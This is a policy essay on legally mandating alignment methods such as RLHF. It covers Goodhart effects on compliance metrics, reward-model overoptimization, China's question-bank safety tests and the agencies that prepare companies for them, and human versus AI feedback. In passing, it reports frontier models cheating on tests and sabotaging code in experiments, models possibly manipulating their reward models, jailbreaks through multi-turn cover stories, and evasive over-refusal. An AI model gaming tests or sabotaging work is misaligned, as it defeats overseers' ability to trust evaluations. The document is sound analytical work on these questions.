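| AI feedback based on written principles | Blocked | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Rule-based rewards | Blocked | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Reasoning over written policies | Blocked | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Documents and stories about good conduct | Blocked | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked, since it doesn't teach values |

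DPO is the clearest case of lock-in under the first wording. It uses the same human judgments as RLHF and optimizes the same objective, but it was presented as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. An inspector who read the statute literally would have called it a violation, so a cautious developer would have kept a reward model and a more complicated training process purely for legal reasons. Small companies would have suffered most, because DPO appealed to developers for being cheap and simple.

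The second wording clearly covers DPO but is hard to apply to everything that came later. People wrote Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's policies, so in a sense those documents express human preferences, as a developer's lawyers would certainly argue. But in 2023, "training on human preferences" usually meant fitting a model to people's choices between answers. The phrase also doesn't specify how much preference data to use or for what purpose, so a handful of comparisons would satisfy it, as would millions of clicks on a thumbs-up button.

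Requiring the "state of the art" blocks hardly anything, and resembles the standard in the EU's Code of Practice. Its weakness is that somebody has to know what the state of the art is. In January 2023 an inspector would have pointed to RLHF, so in practice this wording would initially have required the same thing as the first one. Later the inspector would have depended on what companies chose to publish. Anthropic had improved its safety training by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but Kutasov and colleagues described the new methods in detail only in May 2026. For those six months, a competitor still relying on chat-based RLHF could have cited Anthropic's system card as evidence that it was following the leading practice.

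The GPT-4o update would have satisfied the first two sentences. Under the third, OpenAI could have argued that it was one of the world's leading developers, that it had used its latest techniques, and that its users liked the result.

A statute that defined alignment as RLHF would have had a broader effect than one that only required RLHF, because a definition applies wherever the law uses the word. If another clause required developers to report on their alignment work, the report would have covered human comparisons and left out the constitution, the written policies and the new agent data. Developers could still have done the omitted work, but they would have received no legal credit for it.

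### RLHF as a floor

Supporters of a required method have a good reply to much of this: the law can set a minimum, and developers can add to it. A developer that trains on 100,000 human comparisons can still add written policies, AI judges and newer methods, while a careless competitor at least has to do the basic work.

The history suggests that a law saying developers "shall use RLHF" would not have prevented the move to written policies or the repairs to Claude. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient that developers can add to other kinds of fine-tuning at moderate cost. They judge it largely compatible with AI feedback and with methods that adjust a model's internal workings. The repairs to Claude also lasted when Anthropic ran more reinforcement learning. The law might not have changed much else either, because RLHF makes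 models easier to use as well as safer, and companies therefore already had a commercial reason to adopt it.

The reply fails when a new method is a substitute for the old one. A developer that switches to DPO gains little by also running the older procedure on the same comparisons, and it loses most of the saving if the law requires both.

It also weakens when methods compete for money, staff or time before a release date. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax" and note that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. For the largest companies, human comparisons probably cost little compared with computing. A smaller company might have to choose between comparisons that count toward legal compliance and a test for agents that doesn't, and its legal department would favor the comparisons.

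Methods can interfere with each other, too. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on user feedback, which weakened the reward that was restraining flattery. A law setting a minimum weight for user feedback would have prevented OpenAI from repairing the model by reducing that weight below the minimum. A rule requiring that all training data be filtered with the human-preference reward model would have forced Kutasov and colleagues to use the filter that performed worst.

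Some proposals do not fit a law that sets RLHF as the minimum. Dung and Mai note that debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas RLHF adds alignment after most of the abilities are in place. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, would have to be trained from scratch, and nobody yet knows whether it can be combined with the usual training sequence. A developer attempting either might have to add an RLHF stage that serves no purpose in the design, or apply for an exemption, if the law provides one.

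Even compatible methods add less protection if they fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still one in ten, and the other nine safeguards add nothing to the first. A developer that used human raters, a reward model fitted to their choices and an AI judge trained to imitate them would be doing much more than the law required, even though all three could make the same mistakes.

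## What happens when a required procedure is judged by numbers?

If a law sets a minimum amount of human-feedback training, inspectors need something to measure. The obvious candidates are the number of comparisons raters make, how often raters agree, the hours people spend on review, and the reward model's score for the finished model. Each of these probably correlates with better training when little depends on it. Once permission to release a model depends on one of these measures, companies have a reason to raise it in the cheapest way they can find, which may not make the model safer.

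### Four ways a measure can fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical patterns are liable to break down when policymakers rely on them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons this can happen, and they call for different remedies. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold.

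Suppose a law requires the members of a rating team to agree at least 80% of the time, and inspectors test each team on about 120 pairs of answers. Suppose also that teams' true agreement rates average 73%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Testing a sample of 120 pairs adds random error with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A team that scores 83% is then probably both better than average and lucky. The best estimate of its true rate is 73 + 10 × 9/(9 + 16), or 76.6%, which is below the legal threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. Selecting teams with high scores also selects for favorable errors, even if everyone is honest. Larger samples reduce the effect, but any inexact measure has it to some degree.

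Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary answers, so the reward model learns to favor length. If a law requires a very high score, training will produce answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length no longer helps anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up. To find it, someone has to examine the extreme answers, because a larger sample of ordinary ones won't reveal it.

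Requiring a set number of review hours is an example of causal Goodhart. Careful companies may spend many hours on review and also write clear instructions, hire knowledgeable raters and act on what they find. Hours and quality then rise together because both result from the company's care. A law that requires 10,000 hours increases the hours without making companies more careful. Reviewers work more slowly, or companies hire more of them, and hours no longer correlate with quality.

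Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, owes the state 100,000 comparisons and pays its rating firm for each one. The firm can earn more by supplying easy pairs, or old pairs with a few words changed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Checking the quality of the pairs would help only if the firm can't predict which ones inspectors will read.

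### How far can training push a reward model?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment measuring how the failure develops for the reward model's score. The researchers worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, which are now old, but the experiment's design remains useful.

Collecting enough human judgments to trace the effect precisely would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true standard instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which they held back for validation. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match the gold model's choices. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

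The study optimized answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. An inspector who saw only the proxy score would have thought the model was still improving.

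Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. R is zero at the start. The constant α represents the gain from optimization before over-optimization reduces it, and β determines how quickly that reduction grows. Both constants depend on the optimization method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The logarithmic formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it would imply an infinitely steep rise.

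The formulas also give the stopping point. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Searching through more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse, and the gold score falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

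The best-of-n formula also correctly predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

They link the constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Ordinary noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and α reflects this regressional effect. But under their assumptions, noise alone could never make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which suggests that they stayed more accurate on unusual answers.

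In other results, proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a legal minimum number of comparisons would have some basis. But the comparisons would need to be new. Running through the same data four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. A rating firm that filled its quota with copies would therefore add almost nothing of value.

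A legal limit on drift looks less promising. Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit suited to one method would be badly wrong for the other. The usual penalty for drift worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.)

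The main weakness of the experiment is that a gold model stands in for human judgment. If people prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a gold model fitted to their choices will score it higher too, and that will count as success. The experiment also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model, because the researchers considered their models too weak to do this. They warned that the curves might break down once models could. Frontier models have since cheated on tests and sabotaged code in experiments, so a 2022 curve can't be relied on to show a safe stopping point for a 2026 model.

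Later work suggests that changing the training method doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a known exploit, didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. DPO is also harder to inspect, because it has no reward model whose score an inspector could ask to see.

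The harm from over-optimizing a measure depends on the kind of error in it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how likely very large errors are. For example, one automated judge might often be slightly wrong, while another is nearly always right but gives top marks to any answer containing a certain odd phrase. The second judge might look better in a routine accuracy check, but it would be the worse choice for a legal threshold because hard optimization would produce answers containing the phrase.

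### China's question banks

China already ties the release of AI models to numbers of this kind. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) has an appendix of assessment methods that relies on banks of test questions. Under this standard, a company needs three such banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Result needed |
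|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

People check one sample of answers to the general questions, and keyword filters or classification models check another. Both have to reach 90%.

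The last two rows of the table work well together. A refusal usually contains none of the listed risks, so a model that refused everything would do very well on the first two tests but fail the third. A company also can't block every prompt that mentions a sensitive subject, because the questions the model is supposed to answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", along with gender, health and other topics. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes press reports that mention the same 5% cap in an earlier document from February 2024.

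The 90% figure is an average over all the risks, so a model can reach it while failing some of them completely. The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give a bad answer to every question about privacy and trade secrets and fail only 40 questions, or 2%. It could fail completely on nine of the 14 risks with the lower minimum and still have a true pass rate of 91%. A separate minimum pass rate for each risk would prevent this, although it would require a larger sample of questions on each risk.

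Section 5.1 of the standard goes further than permitting companies to prepare their models for the assessment. One of its example safety measures is to build a bank of questions that make the model produce risky answers, use that bank "to optimize the model", and then test again. This is sensible engineering and common practice among developers. But the standard doesn't tell companies to keep the training questions out of the banks they use for assessment. A company that used the same questions for both would learn much more about how well its model remembered them than about how it handles new ones.

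The company also writes the questions. According to Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft, developers could run all the required tests themselves or use an outside agency, and almost none had chosen an agency. A company that wants an easy pass can make the harmful questions obviously harmful and the innocent ones obviously innocent, and still meet all the minimum sizes and percentages.

### The test-preparation business

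*Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in December, describes the arrangement as an ideological test that chatbots must pass before they go public. Woo also found that the rules had created a business in helping companies pass. Telecomlive's short summary of his reporting, *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, compares the agencies that do this to test-prep services and says they help companies train their chatbots to meet the censorship requirements.

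The 2,000-question exam in the summary is a question bank that the company writes for itself, not a fixed paper set by the government, and 2,000 is the minimum size under the standard. Companies seem to prepare far more. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, from July 2024, put the number at between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse, according to the excerpt in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

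ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* looks more closely at the cheap end of this market. Its writer posed as a student startup that had fine-tuned one of Alibaba's models and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One offered to write all the documents in 15 working days, with a full refund if the regulator rejected them, but left improving the model to the customer.

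So these sellers mostly offer paperwork, while Woo's agencies help with the model itself. A seller who offers refunds for rejection has a stake in approval, which isn't quite the same as a stake in a safer model. Approval can also be valuable, since many local governments require it for subsidies or cheap computing. But some larger firms sell services the exam doesn't require. ChinaTalk mentions RealAI, which markets adversarial testing and monitoring after release as well as help with the filing.

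Training a model on test questions may produce the behavior the regulator wants, rather than just a passing score, if the questions resemble what users ask. There is some evidence that the Chinese system has had real effects. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people toward self-harm.

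In the same article, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Chinese chatbots questioned in English can be easier to "jailbreak" than American ones, meaning users can trick them into ignoring their restrictions. One would expect this weakness from an exam made of single questions. Bit Wise had already noted that the draft required no red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often over several turns of conversation. A model could therefore refuse a direct question every time but answer it when the user came back with a cover story.

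American researchers also found that much of the censorship vanished when they ran Chinese models on their own computers. This is odd because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any processing, so a separate filter shouldn't help a company reach 90%. Companies may have tested the whole service, including the filter. But Woo doesn't specify which models the researchers used, and some may have predated the standard or never gone through a filing.

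Two features of the system make gaming harder. The standard requires companies to update all three question banks at least once a month, and the authorities run their own tests before release. Bit Wise notes that these tests may differ from the ones in the standard. A company therefore can't safely prepare for its own questions alone.

The monthly update is probably the weaker of the two. The Standardization Administration of China sets no minimum number of questions to replace, so changing a handful seems to be enough. Updating the question bank also doesn't automatically require a new assessment. Companies must repeat the assessment after "important" updates to the model, but the standard doesn't define "important".

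### Passing by luck

A company can also pass without studying at all, if it takes the test often enough.

To pass the refusal test, a model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 questions, or 95%. Suppose its true refusal rate is 93%, so it should fail. On average it will wrongly answer 21 of the 300 questions, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The binomial formula gives a 10.3% chance that it answers 15 or fewer and passes. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.103)^5, or about 42%.

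| True refusal rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10.3% | 41.8% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 98.5% |
| 96% | 84.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 97% | 98.0% | Over 99.9% |

The table also shows that honest companies can fail the test if their models only narrowly meet the requirement. A model that refuses 96% of the time meets it but fails about one test in seven. NetEase, the compliance vendor, advised developers to demonstrate at least 97% to satisfy strict regulators, which also provides a sensible margin against failing by chance.

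The five attempts are independent only if the questions are new each time or the bank is very large. With the minimum bank of 500, two samples of 300 must share at least 100 questions. If the model fails 35 of the 500, or 7%, a random sample has only about a 2.6% chance of containing 15 or fewer of those failures. Five attempts raise that chance to about 12%. The large banks that companies reportedly prepare are better tests of a model in most respects, but they make a lucky result more likely for a company that keeps retesting.

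The standard's assessment procedure doesn't limit the number of attempts or require a record of failed ones. Companies are meant to fix their models between attempts, but a company could instead change nothing and draw new samples until one passes by chance, which is a case of regressional Goodhart. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that passed on a later attempt had fixed its model.

Larger samples are the simplest remedy. With 1,000 questions instead of 300, the model that refuses 93% of the time would pass less than 1% of the time. The standard sets 300 only as a minimum and leaves the choice to the company, which has a reason to use more questions if its model is good but to stop at 300 if its model is poor. Alternatively, a regulator could require companies to report every attempt and pool the results. Five attempts would then count as one test of 1,500 questions, so repeating the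 test would give the regulator a more accurate estimate instead of giving the company more chances to pass.

### What makes a measure harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to design measures that resist manipulation. The most obvious is secrecy, because a company that doesn't know the questions has to prepare for the whole subject. A regulator with a big enough bank of questions could draw a new sample for each company and still keep most of them unseen. Such banks exist in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry, developed a safety benchmark with 400,000 prompts in early 2024, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

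Keeping the questions secret can damage fairness, trust and simplicity, which Manheim lists among the properties of a good measure. A company that fails a hidden test can't check whether the grading was right, and may not know what to fix. Secrecy also makes political pressure on the questions harder to spot, which matters a good deal when the subject is censorship. A regulator could publish questions after retiring them, so that outsiders could at least judge past exams.

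Retiring questions regularly also limits how far companies can adapt to any one set. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of a similar practice, refitting a reward model to fresh human judgments during training. Their formula predicts that refitting k times instead of once raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time, which they didn't test. Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two adds as much as going from six to twelve. Refitting helps only with the extremal errors behind β, not the regressional ones behind α. The same pattern seems likely for question banks, although they aren't reward models, so the first few replacements of a stale test should matter most.

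Using several measures helps when a trick that raises one lowers another, as with China's tests for refusing too little and too much. A law on human feedback could do the same. If it measured only the number of comparisons and how often raters agree, a company could raise both by choosing pairs in which one response is clearly better. Requiring a minimum share of close calls would help, because raters tend to disagree about those, which lowers the rate of agreement. But with enough measures, even an honest company may struggle to work out what the regulator wants.

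Manheim also suggests choosing the measure after training. A regulator could require companies to keep records of their comparisons, instructions, review times and disagreements, and only later decide which to examine, so that companies have no single number to aim for. He recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed measure too, which means working out how people would cheat before adopting it. An afternoon of this would probably have shown that a company could meet the 75% accuracy rule by using easy pairs, as Larkfield did.

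The most direct check is on outcomes, meaning what the released model does with real users. GB/T 45654 provides for some of this by requiring companies to have a complaints channel and monitoring staff whose duties include analyzing complaints from outside. According to Woo, the Chinese authorities also announced that they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content during three months of an enforcement campaign. But that figure depends on how hard officials looked and what they counted as harmful, and it would become a target if their superiors began to reward high numbers.

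Outcome checks work best for harms that are common and visible, such as insults or bad medical advice, because a regulator can sample conversations and see whether the rate is falling. They are much less useful for rare disasters. A model that would help someone build a weapon once in ten million conversations will have a clean record for a long time, and measuring its true rate by waiting would mean letting people get that help.

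## Must the feedback come from people?

Every comparison that Larkfield must count under its imaginary statute is supposed to come from a person. Developers now give much of that work to other models, so a legislature that wants "human oversight" of training has to decide which part people must do. Existing law offers little help, because most rules on human oversight cover supervising a finished system rather than the judgments that shaped it.

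### Supervising a system and training one

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

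The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this would be disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum. None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

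Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

The EU may yet change Article 22. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft that member states discussed no longer contained a proposal to weaken the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position in October, but they still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament.

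Neither article governs who supplies the feedback in training. If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, the applicant may be able to have a person review the decision, but has no right to a model trained on human judgments.

A few rules cover training, mostly by requiring records. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to manage annotation and labeling properly, but it doesn't require a person to do the labeling. For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* where developers describe how they annotated their data. The AI Office and national authorities see the answer only on request. The form's sample answer describes a model trained on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values. A developer that used AI feedback could also complete the form, though the example suggests that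 human feedback is the normal answer.

The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with separate headings for AI feedback and for data that hired people labeled. It asks developers to identify the models that generated the feedback but doesn't require them to disclose how much of each kind of data they used.

China's annotation standard comes closest to requiring feedback from people, because a human reviewer must approve every safety item. But the Standardization Administration of China defines annotation as something people or automated tools can do, so a model can write the label as long as a person approves it.

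### How one model judges another

The best-known version of AI feedback is still Anthropic's original one, a six-step procedure used in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022).

1. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest.
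2. They asked the model to criticize its own answer using a written principle, and then to rewrite it. In one example, the model recommended an app for hacking a neighbor's wifi, criticized this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against it. The model went through four such rounds for each prompt, with principles drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
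4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" read both answers and a principle, and chose between them. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers recorded the probabilities behind the choice, so a pair might count as 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B.
5. They combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and fitted a reward model to both.
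6. They trained the model to score highly, as in RLHF.

People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons, but none of those about harm. People also wrote the principles. Bai and colleagues admit they chose these in an ad hoc way for research, and they thought a wider group should develop such principles in future.

Crowd workers judged the new model less harmful than RLHF models that were about equally helpful. The new model also explained its refusals, whereas the earlier RLHF model often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". Human feedback had caused these evasive replies, because the earlier workers had been choosing the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless.

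Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model. In the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, but the older model had learned from people who had no such instruction.

AI feedback also had faults. The model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate, although the rewritten answers were usually better anyway. With too much training, the model became harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is over-optimization, which also occurs with reward models trained on human feedback.

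### AI feedback against human feedback

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, including the rewriting in step 2. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) isolated the source of the feedback. They trained a small PaLM 2 model twice on each of three tasks, once using a reward model that learned from people's choices between answers and once using one that learned from the choices of a much larger PaLM 2 model. The larger model judged each pair of answers in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer for its position. Human evaluators then judged the results.

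| Task | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts | Preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Only the differences in harmlessness were statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the AI-feedback version 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

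They also reported that the AI judge agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (73% to 77%). That comparison probably favors the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident, which are presumably easier. The judge agreed with people less often on helpfulness and harmlessness, at 69% and 72% with the best instructions, and a smaller judge agreed with them only 63% of the time on summaries.

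The experiment has limited relevance today because it used PaLM 2, which is several generations old, and tested only short pieces of text. It also used human evaluators as the final standard, so it couldn't detect errors that people find convincing. But it showed that a law requiring human labels in 2023 would have excluded a cheaper method that performed about as well on ordinary tasks and better on one safety measure.

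AI feedback has since spread beyond choosing between two answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that also evaluate finished systems and grade answers against rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular task. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to subjects where a computer can't simply check the answer.

A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization but inherits many of its problems. It also describes research on combining plentiful, biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, both in the whole dataset and in a random sample, but people prefer it in only 58% of the sample. The judge therefore overstates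 people's preference for longer answers by about 12 points, and the developer can correct for this across the whole dataset without having people label all of it. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones, but they thought other ways of combining them might work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described their written principles and AI graders, but neither has disclosed how much of its feedback comes from people and how much from AI. An inspector enforcing a minimum human share would first have to ask for those figures.

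### What happens when people check machines

Laws on human oversight assume that a person who can correct a machine will do so when it is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 policies based on this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and give its maker someone else to blame. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm.

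Later research supports much of his skepticism. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So people can add most on tasks they still do better than AI, but developers most want AI judges for work that people find hard to check. However, a large part of oversight is catching disastrous mistakes, and an average can hide a person who catches one.

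Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%. Someone who approves an AI's labels all day is in a similar position, usually with less training and less time per case.

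People hired to give feedback may also have a language model do the work for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 online workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study by the same group, the estimate was about 30% when workers received no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half.

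Both studies involved writing. A worker who only has to click on the better of two answers has less to gain from a chatbot, but can still automate the task. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or fake respondents.

If a third of Larkfield's raters quietly ask a chatbot, the company will report 100,000 human comparisons in good faith, but about 33,000 of them will be AI feedback. This is worse than using AI feedback openly, because nobody chose the model as a judge, gave it principles or tested its accuracy. Another company's model may also have made the same mistakes thousands of times under different workers' names.

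### Reasons to require people

A model and its AI judge may share faults. Dung and Mai point out that AI feedback can work even when the judge and the model in training come from the same starting model. Lee and colleagues showed this for helpful conversation, where a model improved by learning from the scores of an identical copy. Using a copy as the judge saves money, but the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it scores.

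Suppose Larkfield's model gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its answers because it learned something false, and training removes every case the judge flags. If the judge misses a tenth of the cases, 0.1% of answers remain dangerous, but if it has the same error as the model and misses nine-tenths, 0.9% do. Training may even make the error more common if the judge scores the false answers highly.

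This is a good argument for an independent judge, and people are one source of independence. A different company's model could be another, although frontier models learn from much of the same text. People aren't fully independent of the model either, since it learned from human writing, and they also like flattery.

Supporters of a human requirement also want someone to be accountable, because a model can't lose its job, testify or pay damages. But contractors on piece rates can't be blamed for a frontier model's behavior either, since they see one pair of answers at a time and have no say in the release. The EU's biometric rule requires its two checkers to have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and few raters have any authority. If accountability is the aim, the law would do better to name a senior employee who must answer for the training objective, whether people or models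 label the data.

Another argument for human feedback is legitimacy. Training a model that advises hundreds of millions of people involves value judgments, and the public might reasonably object if machines made all of them. Paid raters are a poor answer to this objection, because nobody elected them and they follow the company's instructions. It is more direct to let members of the public help write the model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the resulting rules. The group was small, but its members knew they were deciding how the model should behave.

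### Reasons not to

Opponents of requiring human feedback usually argue first that it doesn't scale, and the strength of this argument depends on the task. At one minute each, the 182,831 harm comparisons in Constitutional AI would take a person about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, which any frontier developer could afford. But if a person needs two hours to check the record of what an agent did over a long programming task, 10,000 records would take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, and the developer may need new records for every version of the model. Many tasks are also too hard for raters to understand even with more time, which is one of the limits of RLHF itself.

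Labeling harmful text can hurt the people who do it. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which was building a detector for such text. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI feedback would spare people some of the unpleasant work of provoking models into harmful answers. A law that required a person to read every safety item would bring more of that work back. But Bai and colleagues also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't properly tested and observed.

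Approval can also exist in name only. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs for Larkfield and the law requires a person to approve each one. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each pair finishes in about 139 hours, or three and a half 40-hour weeks, while one who spends a minute on each takes 42 weeks. Both leave a complete record of approvals, so Larkfield has an obvious reason to prefer the faster reviewer.

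British data protection law addresses this problem for automated decisions with a test of whether human involvement was "meaningful". Part of the test is how far the decision came from automated profiling, according to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. A similar test for training might look at how often reviewers overturn the AI's label. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because a reviewer who never overturns a label may not be paying attention, or the AI judge may be very good.

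### Labels, audits or principles

A legislature could require that people label the data, audit samples of AI labels, or write and approve the principles that the AI judge follows.

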